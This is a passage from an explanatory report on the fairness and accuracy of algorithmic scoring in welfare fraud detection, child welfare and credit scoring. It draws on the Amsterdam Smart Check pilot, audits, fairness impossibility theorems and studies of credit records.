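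Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference too small to be statistically significant. An audit that compared only those two figures would have missed the gaps in shortlisting for some types of job. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.4% of women and 9.5% of men, so a woman's chance of being shortlisted was 79% of a man's. For full-time jobs it was 76%. Both ratios fall below 80%, a common American benchmark for possible discrimination. In the lowest-paid jobs and in part-time ones, women did as well as men or slightly better.

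The audit cannot show who or what caused these gaps. TalentClue did not disclose how it ranks people, even to Barcelona Activa. It lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody records whether they do. The data also lacked candidates' skills and experience. Galdón-Clavell argues that women's preferences cannot explain the gap in full-time jobs, because analysts choose which candidates to match with which jobs. That goes too far, since analysts may be following candidates' stated preferences.

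People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's workforce, but none appear in the data. Even severe discrimination would probably leave a few of them among half a million entries, so a registration rule or an error in preparing the data seems more likely. The audit allows for both explanations.

The gap between the sexes also shrank, from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates halved for everyone over the same period, which would narrow any gap measured in percentage points, but this gap also fell relative to the average rate, from about 36% of it to about 14%. Women's relative position therefore improved, though the reasons can't be determined from the data. An auditor who saw only one of those years would have formed a very different picture of the service.

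### A child-welfare model in Latin America

Galdon Clavell and Magaard also describe a national model that scores 3.9 million children every month so that local offices can decide whom to help first. Their organisation, Eticas, audited it in 2019 and 2020 for the ministry responsible. The ministry received the report in March 2020, but nobody published it. The two auditors released the main findings in 2026 without naming the country. Eticas wants funders to make such audits compulsory, and outsiders cannot check its account against the original report.

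The model draws on 280 variables from seven official sources, including school and criminal records. The government presented its score as a child's risk of having their rights violated, but the label the model was trained to predict was entry into a programme that separates children from their families. The developers tested five possible labels and chose this one because the model could predict it best. A child whose abuse no agency has noticed does not count as a case under this label, so the model learns to treat children like her as safe.

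The developers reported an "area under the curve" of 0.94. This means the model gives a randomly chosen child who was later separated a higher score than a randomly chosen child who was not 94% of the time, which is different from being right about 94% of children. The system suggests alerts for the 5% of children with the highest scores, and at that threshold it flagged 73% of those who were later separated.

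About 3 children in 1,000 are separated from their families. Of the 300 such children in a group of 100,000, the model would flag 219 and miss 81. It would also flag about 4,780 children who were never separated, a false discovery rate of about 96%, but flagging 5% of children at random would find only 15 of the 300. The model ranks children far better than Rotterdam's model ranked claimants, and a needless visit from someone offering help does less harm than a needless fraud investigation. But a caseworker who hears "94%" could wrongly assume that an unflagged child is safe.

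Other faults are harder to excuse. Every month the system scores 16- and 17-year-olds and children without information on their parents, although the developers left both groups out of the training data. Citizens were 1.62 times as likely as foreign children to get a high score, probably because many migrant children have no national identity number and leave few records. The developers deliberately excluded indigenous status, but indigenous children still received higher scores, and the exclusion only made this harder to monitor. Galdon Clavell and Magaard assume the model is still in use.

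### How the agencies' defences hold up

Agencies often reply that a flag is not a penalty. Cnaf points out that staff decide whether to check a household, and that checks also uncover money it owes claimants. In its 2025 accounts, arrears owed to claimants made up 45% of the sums found by automatic checks, but only 12% of those found by on-site checks. The new model is designed to find overpayments, so the households it picks should expect to lose money more often than gain it. A home search is a burden even for people who owe nothing. The defence is much stronger for the child-welfare model, where a flag is supposed to bring help.

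Another defence of secrecy is that publishing a model would teach cheats how to avoid it. Cnaf weakened this argument by publishing the new version of its model on 15 January 2026 and still defending the secrecy of its code in court five days later (La Quadrature du Net, 2026). Many of the inputs would also be hard to fake, such as having a child over 19 or an income that employers report directly. The argument has some force for one input in the new model, a count of how often people lower the income figures that the agency has filled in for them. A cheat who reads the code may stop doing this, but so may an honest claimant whose employer reported too much.

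Agencies can also argue that people, like models, choose unfairly, and the audits support this. Rotterdam's officials investigated young men because of where they lived, and Barcelona's analysts could filter out women without leaving a trace. With a model, an auditor can at least change one detail and measure the effect, which nobody can do with an official's hunch.

But an agency can also choose people at random, which singles out no group. Notes from Cnaf's ethics committee, Cnaf (2025), record that the Council of Europe has urged governments since 2017 to abandon targeting models, and that the agency will find it hard to avoid a debate about random checks. Rotterdam would have detected about 105 fewer cases in every 1,000 investigations if it had switched to random checks. Random checks would be close to useless for a service looking for the 300 children in 100,000 whom the state will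 separate from their families.

Since March 2025, France has also pre-filled income declarations for 6.4 million people with data from employers and other agencies, and claimants accept 96% of them unchanged. Cnaf expects this to prevent many of the mistakes that its model was built to find, which would reduce the need for checks.

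## A live trial: Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

Amsterdam built a welfare model called Smart Check, trying to avoid every fault that auditors had found elsewhere. Unlike Rotterdam, which never ran its own bias check, Amsterdam tested its model repeatedly. It also took outside advice, excluded details such as age and nationality, and gave journalists the code. The city tried Smart Check on real applicants in 2023 and abandoned it the same year. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* credits the city with following all the usual advice on responsible AI, so carelessness cannot easily explain the failure.

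### What the city built

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and passes anything suspicious to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model to do the first screening so that investigators would look into fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those investigations. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much must repay it. The city expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

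Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", which learns a separate effect for each feature and adds the effects up, so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. A score above 0.56 flagged the application for further investigation. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one enforcement officer then checked whether the case deserved an investigation, a second carried it out, and an employee of another department made the decision.

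The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had labelled more than half of these cases "worth investigating", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

### The panel that wanted it stopped

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. After meetings that began in autumn 2021, the city reduced the number of variables and dropped age. In March 2022 the council still wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

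That 3% is plausible. If caseworkers flag 7% of people and fewer than half of the investigations find anything, at most about 3.5% turn out to have a problem.

The city went ahead anyway, and told its elected councillors about the project only in the month the pilot was due to start. The city's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* later presented the committee as an example of good practice that had given "valuable input" on the algorithm, without mentioning that the committee had asked the city to stop.

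### Four ways to count wrongful flags

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Experts then re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

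Fairness between groups can be measured in several ways, and the same model can pass on one measure and fail on another. Let TP be the number of people flagged rightly, FP the number flagged wrongly, TN the number rightly left alone and FN the number whose errors the model missed. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first model:

| Measure | Formula | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
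| Flagged rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | FP / everyone | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 43.88% | 25.86% |

On three of the measures, the model treated non-Dutch applicants more harshly. But the false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning flags on them were wrong more often.

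Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate shows that 40% of the non-Dutch and 53% of the Dutch were not worth investigating. The base rates of people worth investigating were therefore about 60% and 47%. Since caseworkers ordinarily flagged 7%, these figures probably describe past investigations rather than everyday applications.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate. An office needs only the results for flagged people, whereas the false positive rate also requires knowing which unflagged people had done nothing wrong, and offices seldom check.

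But the city's choice would have left a large gap for people who had made no mistake. If the false positive share had been 13.70% in both groups, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a blameless Dutch applicant. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, would not count that gap as unfair. It argues that equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair procedure, and that a score with the same meaning in both groups must produce unequal false positive rates whenever base rates differ. That is a good defence if the base rates are facts about the applicants, but in Amsterdam they partly depended on whom caseworkers had suspected and how investigators had labelled them.

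### What the impossibility results rule out

Some of the conflict between these measures is arithmetic. The false positive share equals the flagged rate multiplied by the false discovery rate, so for non-Dutch applicants it is 53.04% × 33.33% = 17.68%. Two groups flagged at different rates can have the same false discovery rate and the same false positive share only if the model never flags anyone wrongly.

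Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a more general result while studying COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was right equally often for both groups. Both were correct. With p for the base rate, FDR for the false discovery rate, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the miss rate, meaning the share of true cases the model fails to flag, Chouldechova's equation can be written as

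FPR = p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have different base rates but the same false discovery rate, their false positive rates and false negative rates cannot both be equal unless the model makes no false flags. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They wanted scores to meet three conditions. In each group, 30% of the people given a 30% risk should have the trait being predicted, and likewise for other scores. People who have the trait should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't have it. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can nearly hold only if one of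 those is nearly true. The theorem applies to people who assign risk scores as well as to software, so returning the decisions to caseworkers doesn't avoid it.

These theorems rule out equality on all the measures at once. Lighthouse Reports goes further, claiming that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another. The first model's figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had cancelled 22.5% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants by lottery. Their flagged rate would fall to about 41%, and their false positive share would fall to 13.7%, matching the Dutch share. The gap in flagged rates would shrink from 18 percentage points to under 7, and the gap in false positive rates from 18 to 8. The gap in false discovery rates would stay the same, because a lottery cancels right and wrong flags in the same proportion. None of the four gaps would widen. There are serious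 objections to the lottery that aren't mathematical, since the city would miss about 8 more errors per 100 non-Dutch applicants and would treat people differently because of their nationality.

The conflict also shrinks if small differences are acceptable. With the two base rates above, if 35% of flags are wrong in both groups and the model misses half the errors in each, Chouldechova's equation gives false positive rates of 40% and 24%. If the false discovery rates and miss rates may each differ by five points between the groups, the gap in false positive rates can fall from 16 points to 6. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found many such near-fair models in five real datasets, even with moderate differences in base rates. The models were often easier to find when there were fewer places to allocate. But neither the theorems nor these findings can determine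 how large a gap an applicant should have to accept.

### Reweighting the past

To remove the bias against non-Western applicants, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, set out the standard formula for this method, which is called reweighting:

weight = (share of cases in the group × share of cases with the label) / share of cases with both.

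Suppose that 700 of 1,000 past cases concern people with a Western nationality, and that 350 of those were worth investigating, as were 210 of the other 300. That makes 560 in 1,000, or 56%. If nationality made no difference, 168 of the 300 non-Western cases would have been worth investigating, so each of the 210 counts as 168/210, or 0.8 of a case. Each non-Western case that was not worth investigating counts as about 1.47 cases. In the weighted data both groups have a rate of 56%, and the software can no longer learn that one group was riskier.

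When the city tested the reweighted model on the earlier applications, it seemed to work. Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the disparity for full-time parents, whom the first model already wrongly flagged more often than other people. Nobody had tried to correct the bias against men. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women.

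Ionescu and colleagues simulated 3,000 medical datasets, all with correct labels, to examine who is worse off after such improvements. Reweighting narrowed the gap between two groups' miss rates, but partly by missing more patients in the group with the higher base rate. When that group was a minority, these additional misses accounted for about three quarters of the narrowing. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed them.

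A patient whom a scoring system misses goes without treatment, but a welfare applicant it misses avoids an investigation. Reweighting in Amsterdam would therefore tend to burden Western applicants, by flagging more of them. This corrected an injustice if investigators had been too quick to label non-Western applicants, but created one if their old labels were accurate. The city could not tell which was true, because its only evidence was the investigators' own judgements.

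### The pilot

From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened all incoming applications, nearly 1,600 in total, and its flags could now lead to real investigations. Investigations increased, although the city had hoped to reduce them, and flagged applications were about as likely to deserve investigation as those flagged by caseworkers. The bias had also changed direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

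The city had done something rare and measured its caseworkers' errors too, which allows a comparison:

| Who did the screening | Nationality wrongly flagged more | Sex wrongly flagged more |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, earlier applications | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, earlier applications | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live | Dutch | Women |

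The live model showed the same biases as the people it replaced. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project, which had cost roughly €500,000 plus €35,000 for Deloitte. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. Caseworkers resumed the screening, although they were biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision".

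### Why it failed

The threshold was almost certainly too low. In the training data, where about half the cases were worth investigating, a score of 0.56 meant a slightly better than even chance that a case was one of them. If only 7% of ordinary applicants were worth investigating, the same evidence would imply a chance of about 9%. Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix by raising the threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but the low one does not obviously explain why the bias reversed.

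A more serious problem is that the model had learned from people whom officials had already chosen to investigate, but then had to screen everyone. In the figures for the first model, it flagged 44% of the Dutch applicants who were worth investigating and 26% of those who were not, a likelihood ratio of only 1.7. For non-Dutch applicants the ratio was about 1.35. At a 7% base rate, even the higher ratio would have made only about 11% of flags correct, whereas nearly half of the caseworkers' investigations found something. The model may have done better than this on ordinary applicants, because suspicious cases are harder to tell from one another than from plainly correct ones. But the city had no random sample with which to check this in advance.

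Subjective labels could distort the results as well as the training. Officials decided whether each flag had been justified. If they were more lenient towards women or Dutch applicants, more of the flags on those groups would count as wrong. This might be one reason the live model and the caseworkers showed the same pattern.

Chance may also have contributed to the gap. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 72 men and 88 women, a difference of 22%. A gap at least that large would appear about 18% of the time even if the model treated men and women identically. If it wrongly flagged 180 men and 220 women, also a 22% difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large only about 2% of the time. The city compared several groups, which made it more likely that at least one gap arose by chance.

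The trial also lacked a proper comparison group. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could compare it only with the caseworkers' earlier record. Pulitzer Center, however, describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. When the city later reran parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not reproduce all of its figures.

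The pilot shows that a model can pass a bias test on past applications and then fail one on new applications. Three months was too short to show whether the new bias would have lasted, or whether a higher threshold and better data would have removed it.

### Better engineering or a different task

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. They have a point, since the city abandoned a flawed model that it could measure and adjust, in favour of a human process that it had measured only once. The obvious next step was to investigate some applicants at random, which would have given the city labels that didn't depend on anyone's suspicions. The city later proposed something similar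 for its staff. In a 2024 letter to councillors, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, it planned to add random checks to those prompted by warning signs, to find out whether bias plays a role.

De Zwart thinks no refinement would have helped, because he considers it illegitimate to judge people's future conduct by data about the past. The Participation Council objected that the city should not score every applicant to find 3% of them, which would still have applied if the pilot had gone perfectly. Even the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), written for the city's own developers, calls structural bias primarily a social issue and secondarily a technical one.

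The pilot cannot settle this disagreement because the two sides want different things from it. De Koning's view implies that a better model would pass, and the city could have tested that. De Zwart's view concerns what a government may do to people who have asked for help, and the objection also applies to some of the caseworkers' screening. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, accepts this and says the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory.

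Harry Bodaar, the city's welfare policy adviser, now says Amsterdam will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. De Zwart has suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied. It would also make mistakes, but the people it wrongly flagged would get an offer of help they didn't need instead of an investigation.

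## Natural experiments and file checks: credit scores

Unlike Amsterdam, lenders have millions of past cases, and they can see whether each borrower kept up with payments without relying on an official's opinion. Credit scores are therefore a good test of how well a behavioural score can work when data are plentiful. They also provide the best causal evidence on whether a bad record makes later life worse, because some records disappear on a fixed date.

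### From repayment records to points

The label for a credit score is default, which score makers typically define as falling at least 90 days behind on a payment. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021), a study of the credit files of 50 million Americans, lists five inputs to the usual score: the number of accounts a person has, the length of her credit history, her past defaults, how much she owes relative to her limits, and how varied her loans are. US rules keep race and income out of the score.

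The simplest way to turn these records into a score is logistic regression, the method behind the French family benefits model. In an invented example, a woman with a long, clean file has odds of default of 1 to 32, or about a 3% chance. A past default would multiply those odds by 4, and a credit card at its limit would double them. With both, her odds would be 8 to 32, or 1 to 4, a 20% chance of default. Logistic regression gives the same result by adding weights, the logarithms of these numbers: −3.47 + 1.39 + 0.69 = −1.39, and 1 / (1 + e^1.39) is 20%.

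The score maker then converts the odds into points. Our example uses the formula

score = 500 + 40 × log₂(odds of repaying).

| Score | Odds of repaying | Chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 32 to 1 | 3% |
| 660 | 16 to 1 | 6% |
| 620 | 8 to 1 | 11% |
| 580 | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| 540 | 2 to 1 | 33% |

The woman would have scored 700 with a clean file, but the default lowered her score by 80 points and the full card by another 40, leaving her at 580. A 40-point change doubles or halves the odds, so losing 40 points adds 3 percentage points of risk at the top of this table but 13 at the bottom.

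A credit score is a risk model whose result is given in points. Credit scoring companies keep their formulas secret, and Germans have challenged the credit agency Schufa in court over this.

### What scores replaced

Fifty years ago, Americans typically applied for a loan in person, and a loan officer decided whether to lend and at what price. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) write in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* that many people saw this discretion as a likely source of discrimination. An officer could hold an applicant's skin colour or accent against them without writing it down. A formula that uses only repayment records cannot consider either directly, though those records may still act as proxies for them.

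Scores also predict default fairly well. Blattner and Nelson tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used American score, on mortgage applicants. For applicants with no past default, the area under the curve was 0.82, which means the score ranked someone who later defaulted as riskier than someone who didn't 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For applicants with a severe default on file, the area under the curve was 0.72.

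### Mistakes in the file

A good formula still gives a bad score if the file is wrong. The best measure of how often this happens comes from a study that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent to Congress in December 2012. In the study, 1,001 people chosen to resemble the general public reviewed 2,968 of their own credit reports with an assistant who helped them spot possible errors. Participants disputed the errors with the credit bureaus, which compile the reports. Fair Isaac, the company that develops the FICO score, rescored the files.

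A quarter of the participants found errors that might affect their scores, and a fifth got at least one corrected. Scores changed for slightly more than a tenth of participants, and by more than 25 points for about one in 20. On the scale in our example, a 25-point difference changes the odds of default by roughly half. Only one person in 250 had a change of more than 100 points, but that figure is very rough because it represents about four people.

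One in 20 is a better estimate of how many people a mistake could cost money than the usually quoted one in five who have an error, because most of those errors made little or no difference to the score. Even the lower figure probably leaves out some errors, because participants had little reason to dispute a mistake in their favour. But a bureau may also delete an entry simply because the lender fails to confirm it, which doesn't prove that the entry was wrong.

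Newer official figures look far worse. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that takes complaints about financial companies, received 5.8 million complaints about credit or consumer reporting in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). That was 88% of all its complaints. Some people said they had lost jobs and apartments because of errors. Companies closed 40% of the credit reporting complaints they received with "non-monetary relief", which can mean correcting the report.

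The complaints do not show that millions of Americans had errors corrected. One mistake can lead to four complaints, one against each of the three big bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) and one against the lender. Credit repair firms file complaints as part of their business, including some about accurate records, and AI tools have made this easier. The companies also disagreed about what counts as relief. In June 2026 the CFPB itself said it could not rely on the complaints to reflect consumers' actual experiences. The FTC's study is much smaller and older, but it sampled the public rather than people with a grievance, so it is still the better guide to how common errors are.

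The complaints are more useful as evidence of how the bureaus handle them. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) found that all three bureaus were taking more than 50 days on average to respond by mid-2025, and that they sent some near-identical replies more than 1,000 times each. About 90% of the people who complained said they had already disputed the problem with the bureau. Experian's records confirmed an earlier dispute at about the same rate, but Equifax's did so in only around 37% of cases and TransUnion's in about 30%. People with an error often complain about all three bureaus, so the gap probably has more to do with how the companies keep records than with how their customers behave.

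Those records have mattered more since February 2026, when the CFPB began telling people to dispute an error with the bureau before complaining to the CFPB. It is also considering letting bureaus send back complaints from people who haven't done so. If it does, someone whose earlier dispute a bureau failed to record could lose this route of appeal. NCLC, a consumer law group, objects in its statement *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026) that people must also agree to "legally dubious" statements about their eligibility before they can ask for help.

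### Thin files

A credit file can be completely accurate and still contain too little information for a reliable score. Blattner and Nelson found that scores ranked minority applicants about 7% less accurately than other applicants, and people in the lowest quarter of incomes about 9% less accurately than the rest, as measured by the area under the curve.

A lender never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid, just as Amsterdam's welfare office didn't learn about claims it never checked. Blattner and Nelson got around this by checking whether people who were refused a mortgage fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the next two years.

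An invented example shows how noisy scores can harm good borrowers even when the scores are right on average. Suppose 100 people have long credit histories. Half have a 4% risk of default and half a 20% risk, and the score can tell them apart. Another 100 people have the same mix of risks but short histories, so the score can't separate them and rates everyone's risk at 12%. A lender that accepts risks up to 10% will approve 50 people in the first group and nobody in the second. The 50 reliable people with short histories are rejected because they have no way to show that they are reliable. A lender with a limit of 15% would approve everyone in the second group, including the bad risks, so noise harms good borrowers most when lenders are strict.

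The gaps in accuracy between groups hardly changed when Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group, gave minority and low-income cases more weight, and tried both simple and complex methods with up to 219 variables. Differences in the length, variety and default history of people's credit files explained much more, roughly half of the gap. The area under the curve was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two.

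The rest of the gap was mostly among people who had never defaulted. Adding data from payday lenders, which poorer borrowers may use and whose records don't reach the main bureaus, didn't help. Blattner and Nelson think these groups may lose income suddenly more often, which no credit file could predict.

Using a model of mortgage lending, they estimate that making scores equally precise for everyone could shrink the gaps in approval rates by up to half. This estimate depends on assumptions about how lenders combine scores with other information, but it suggests that the missing data matter a great deal. The problem can also perpetuate itself, because someone refused a loan for having a short credit history can't use that loan to build a longer one.

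Lenders could have a person review uncertain cases. But *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that groups with noisier histories would then face more of these reviews, which can themselves be a burden.

### What happens when a bad record disappears

People with bad credit records earn less and find it harder to get work, but the records may not be the cause. Losing a job can lead to both the missed payments and the later poverty. Researchers have therefore studied what happens when a bad record disappears on a legal or customary deadline, since the person is the same the day after as the day before.

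A policy change in Sweden shortened the time that defaults stayed on file. Bos, Breza and Liberman (2018) used this change in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* to study people who had defaulted on pawnshop loans. They found that an extra year with a bad record reduced employment by 3 percentage points and annual wages by about $1,000. The fall in credit was only a quarter as large. More people became self-employed, presumably because self-employment doesn't require passing an employer's credit check, and fewer moved. The burden fell mainly on the most creditworthy of the past defaulters.

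The American study, *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2019), is larger. US bankruptcies come in two main kinds. Under Chapter 7, debtors give up assets that the law doesn't protect and have most of their debts cancelled. Under Chapter 13, they repay part of what they owe over three to five years. Credit bureaus delete the note of a Chapter 13 bankruptcy, known as a flag, after seven years, but keep a Chapter 7 flag for ten. So in the eighth year, only the Chapter 7 group still has a flag.

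Dobbie and colleagues compared how the two groups' outcomes changed at that point, a method called difference-in-differences. The comparison is valid only if the groups would otherwise have followed the same path. The researchers cannot prove that, but the paths were almost identical before the flags came off. They used credit records for about 300,000 people and tax records for 3.5 million.

| Outcome | Before removal | Effect of removal |
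|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 594 | +9 points, at once |
| Credit card limit | $2,784 | +$1,328 after three years |
| Credit card balance | $1,819 | +$781 after three years |
| Share with a mortgage | 41% | +2 percentage points after one year |
| Employment | not given here | +0.2 percentage points after three years |

Access to credit improved a lot, but employment hardly changed. With 95% confidence, the data rule out an increase in employment of more than 0.4 percentage points, or four people in every 1,000. Bos and colleagues' estimate amounts to 30 in every 1,000.

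Dobbie and colleagues attribute the difference to how common debt trouble is in each country. In surveys from 2007 and 2008, fewer than 1% of Swedish households were behind on a mortgage and fewer than 1% on another loan, while 20.8% of American households were late on debt payments. A Swedish employer who sees a default may therefore think something is seriously wrong with the applicant, whereas American employers see bad records often.

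That is plausible, but the two studies also tested different things. Swedish records disappear after about three years, so the American flags were more than twice as old. Removing a flag raised the average score only from 594 to about 603, so an employer who looked at the rest of the file would often still have seen a poor credit history. Dobbie and colleagues acknowledge that their results are less informative about newer flags or other kinds of bad record, which employers may take more seriously.

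A second test by the researchers partly answers this objection. Eleven US states restricted employers' use of credit checks. These restrictions should hide recent and serious problems as well as old bankruptcies, yet the researchers found no effect on employment there either. Together, the two tests make it unlikely that credit checks keep large numbers of Americans out of work, although some people may still lose particular jobs because of them.

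In both countries, then, a bad record itself did harm, apart from the troubles that caused it. It reduced people's employment in Sweden and their access to credit in the United States. This doesn't show that the Americans should have had that credit, because the bankruptcy flag did help predict who would fall behind on payments. Dobbie and colleagues found that people whose flags had recently disappeared were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card within three years than people with similar scores who had never gone bankrupt, of whom 19.3% fell behind.

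Deleting a record of default may therefore hurt other borrowers. *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information* argues that if lenders can't tell past defaulters from other people, they may charge everyone in the pool more or lend them less. Most bad marks stay on file for three years in Sweden, six in Britain and Canada, and 15 in Brazil. The Swedish result is a good argument for a short period, since the record there did the most harm to the people most likely to repay.

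### Who gains from a more powerful model

Lenders have been moving from simple scores to machine learning, which can pick up patterns that logistic regression misses. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches using US mortgage data and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the change.

A more accurate model always leaves some borrowers worse off. If an old model gave two people a 10% risk each, and a new one correctly gives them 5% and 15%, one will get a cheaper loan and the other a more expensive one. The borrowers whose estimated risk rose were disproportionately Black or Hispanic. Fuster and colleagues found that most of this effect came from the new model better capturing how the permitted facts relate to default. Less of it came from what they call triangulation, in which a flexible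 model works out people's race from a combination of other facts.

In their summary for the economics site VoxEU, Fuster and colleagues report that machine learning widened the gaps in interest rates among people who got a mortgage, but helped disadvantaged groups get one. Blattner and Nelson cite an earlier version of the study as a warning that approvals could fall. These are predictions from a model of the market, not observations of what lenders did.

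Coots and colleagues have since examined a real lender, a large American online platform that approves and prices loans with no human involvement. It gave them data on 79,251 personal loans from 2019, including every variable its model used. They compared profits across groups rather than default rates, because default rates can differ even if the lender treats everyone alike. If it accepts everyone whose risk of default is below 10%, a group with many members just under 10% will default more often than a group with most of its members near 2%. But a lender that judges risk correctly and prices loans to match should earn about the same return on each group.

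| Borrowers | Annual return to the lender |
|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, which should have made Black borrowers and men slightly more profitable. Instead, they were less profitable, because the model underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of lending to women. Women were in effect paying too much, although the model had no data on borrowers' sex.

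This can be true even though Fuster and colleagues found that Black borrowers tend to lose from machine learning. Fuster's team compared new prices with old ones, while Coots and colleagues compared prices with actual repayment. A group can pay more than it did under the old model and still pay less than its risk would justify.

Coots and colleagues found that giving the model each borrower's race and sex would correct the errors, whereas Blattner and Nelson found that adding such information hardly improved accuracy. These results are also compatible, because Blattner and Nelson measured whether scores put people in the right order. A model can rank women perfectly among themselves and still overestimate every woman's risk. Adding sex to the model would correct those estimates without changing the order among women.

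The correction would lower prices for women and raise them for Black borrowers, and US fair lending law forbids it in both cases. Many people would welcome the first change and object to the second, so they would need a reason other than accuracy to treat the two differently. The study is limited to one platform, and its comparison of profits includes only people who got loans. The platform inferred borrowers' race and sex from their names and locations, which is bound to misclassify some people. It withheld its own risk score, so the researchers tested a model they had built from the same variables. The loans ran for three years from 2019, so the pandemic may have affected who repaid.

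### Insurance, jobs, utilities and homes

Credit files are now used beyond lending. Insurers use them to set prices, utility companies to decide whether a new customer must pay a deposit, and landlords to choose tenants. Landlords often rely on separate tenant scores built partly on credit data. In a survey cited by Dobbie and colleagues, 60% of American employers checked the background of at least some candidates in 2010, up from 25% in 1998. Ivanchev, writing for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, noted that such uses were growing but that few researchers had tested their effects.

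This is scope creep, usually defended on the grounds that a person who pays her bills will also be a careful driver, a good employee or a reliable tenant. Dobbie and colleagues tested that claim for jobs. A recently deleted bankruptcy flag predicted missed loan payments but was almost useless for predicting employment. People with and without a deleted flag differed by at most 0.9 percentage points in their chance of still having the same job three years later, and by less than 0.02 points in their chance of having any job. An employer therefore gains nothing by rejecting applicants over an old bankruptcy. The finding doesn't carry over to insurance or renting, which involve different outcomes and would need their own tests.

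US law only partly restricts these uses. An employer needs an applicant's written permission to obtain a credit report. Eleven states had passed limits on employers' credit checks by 2019, but bills in Congress to ban most of these checks nationally failed. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts bar car insurers from using credit records to set prices, while most other states allow it.

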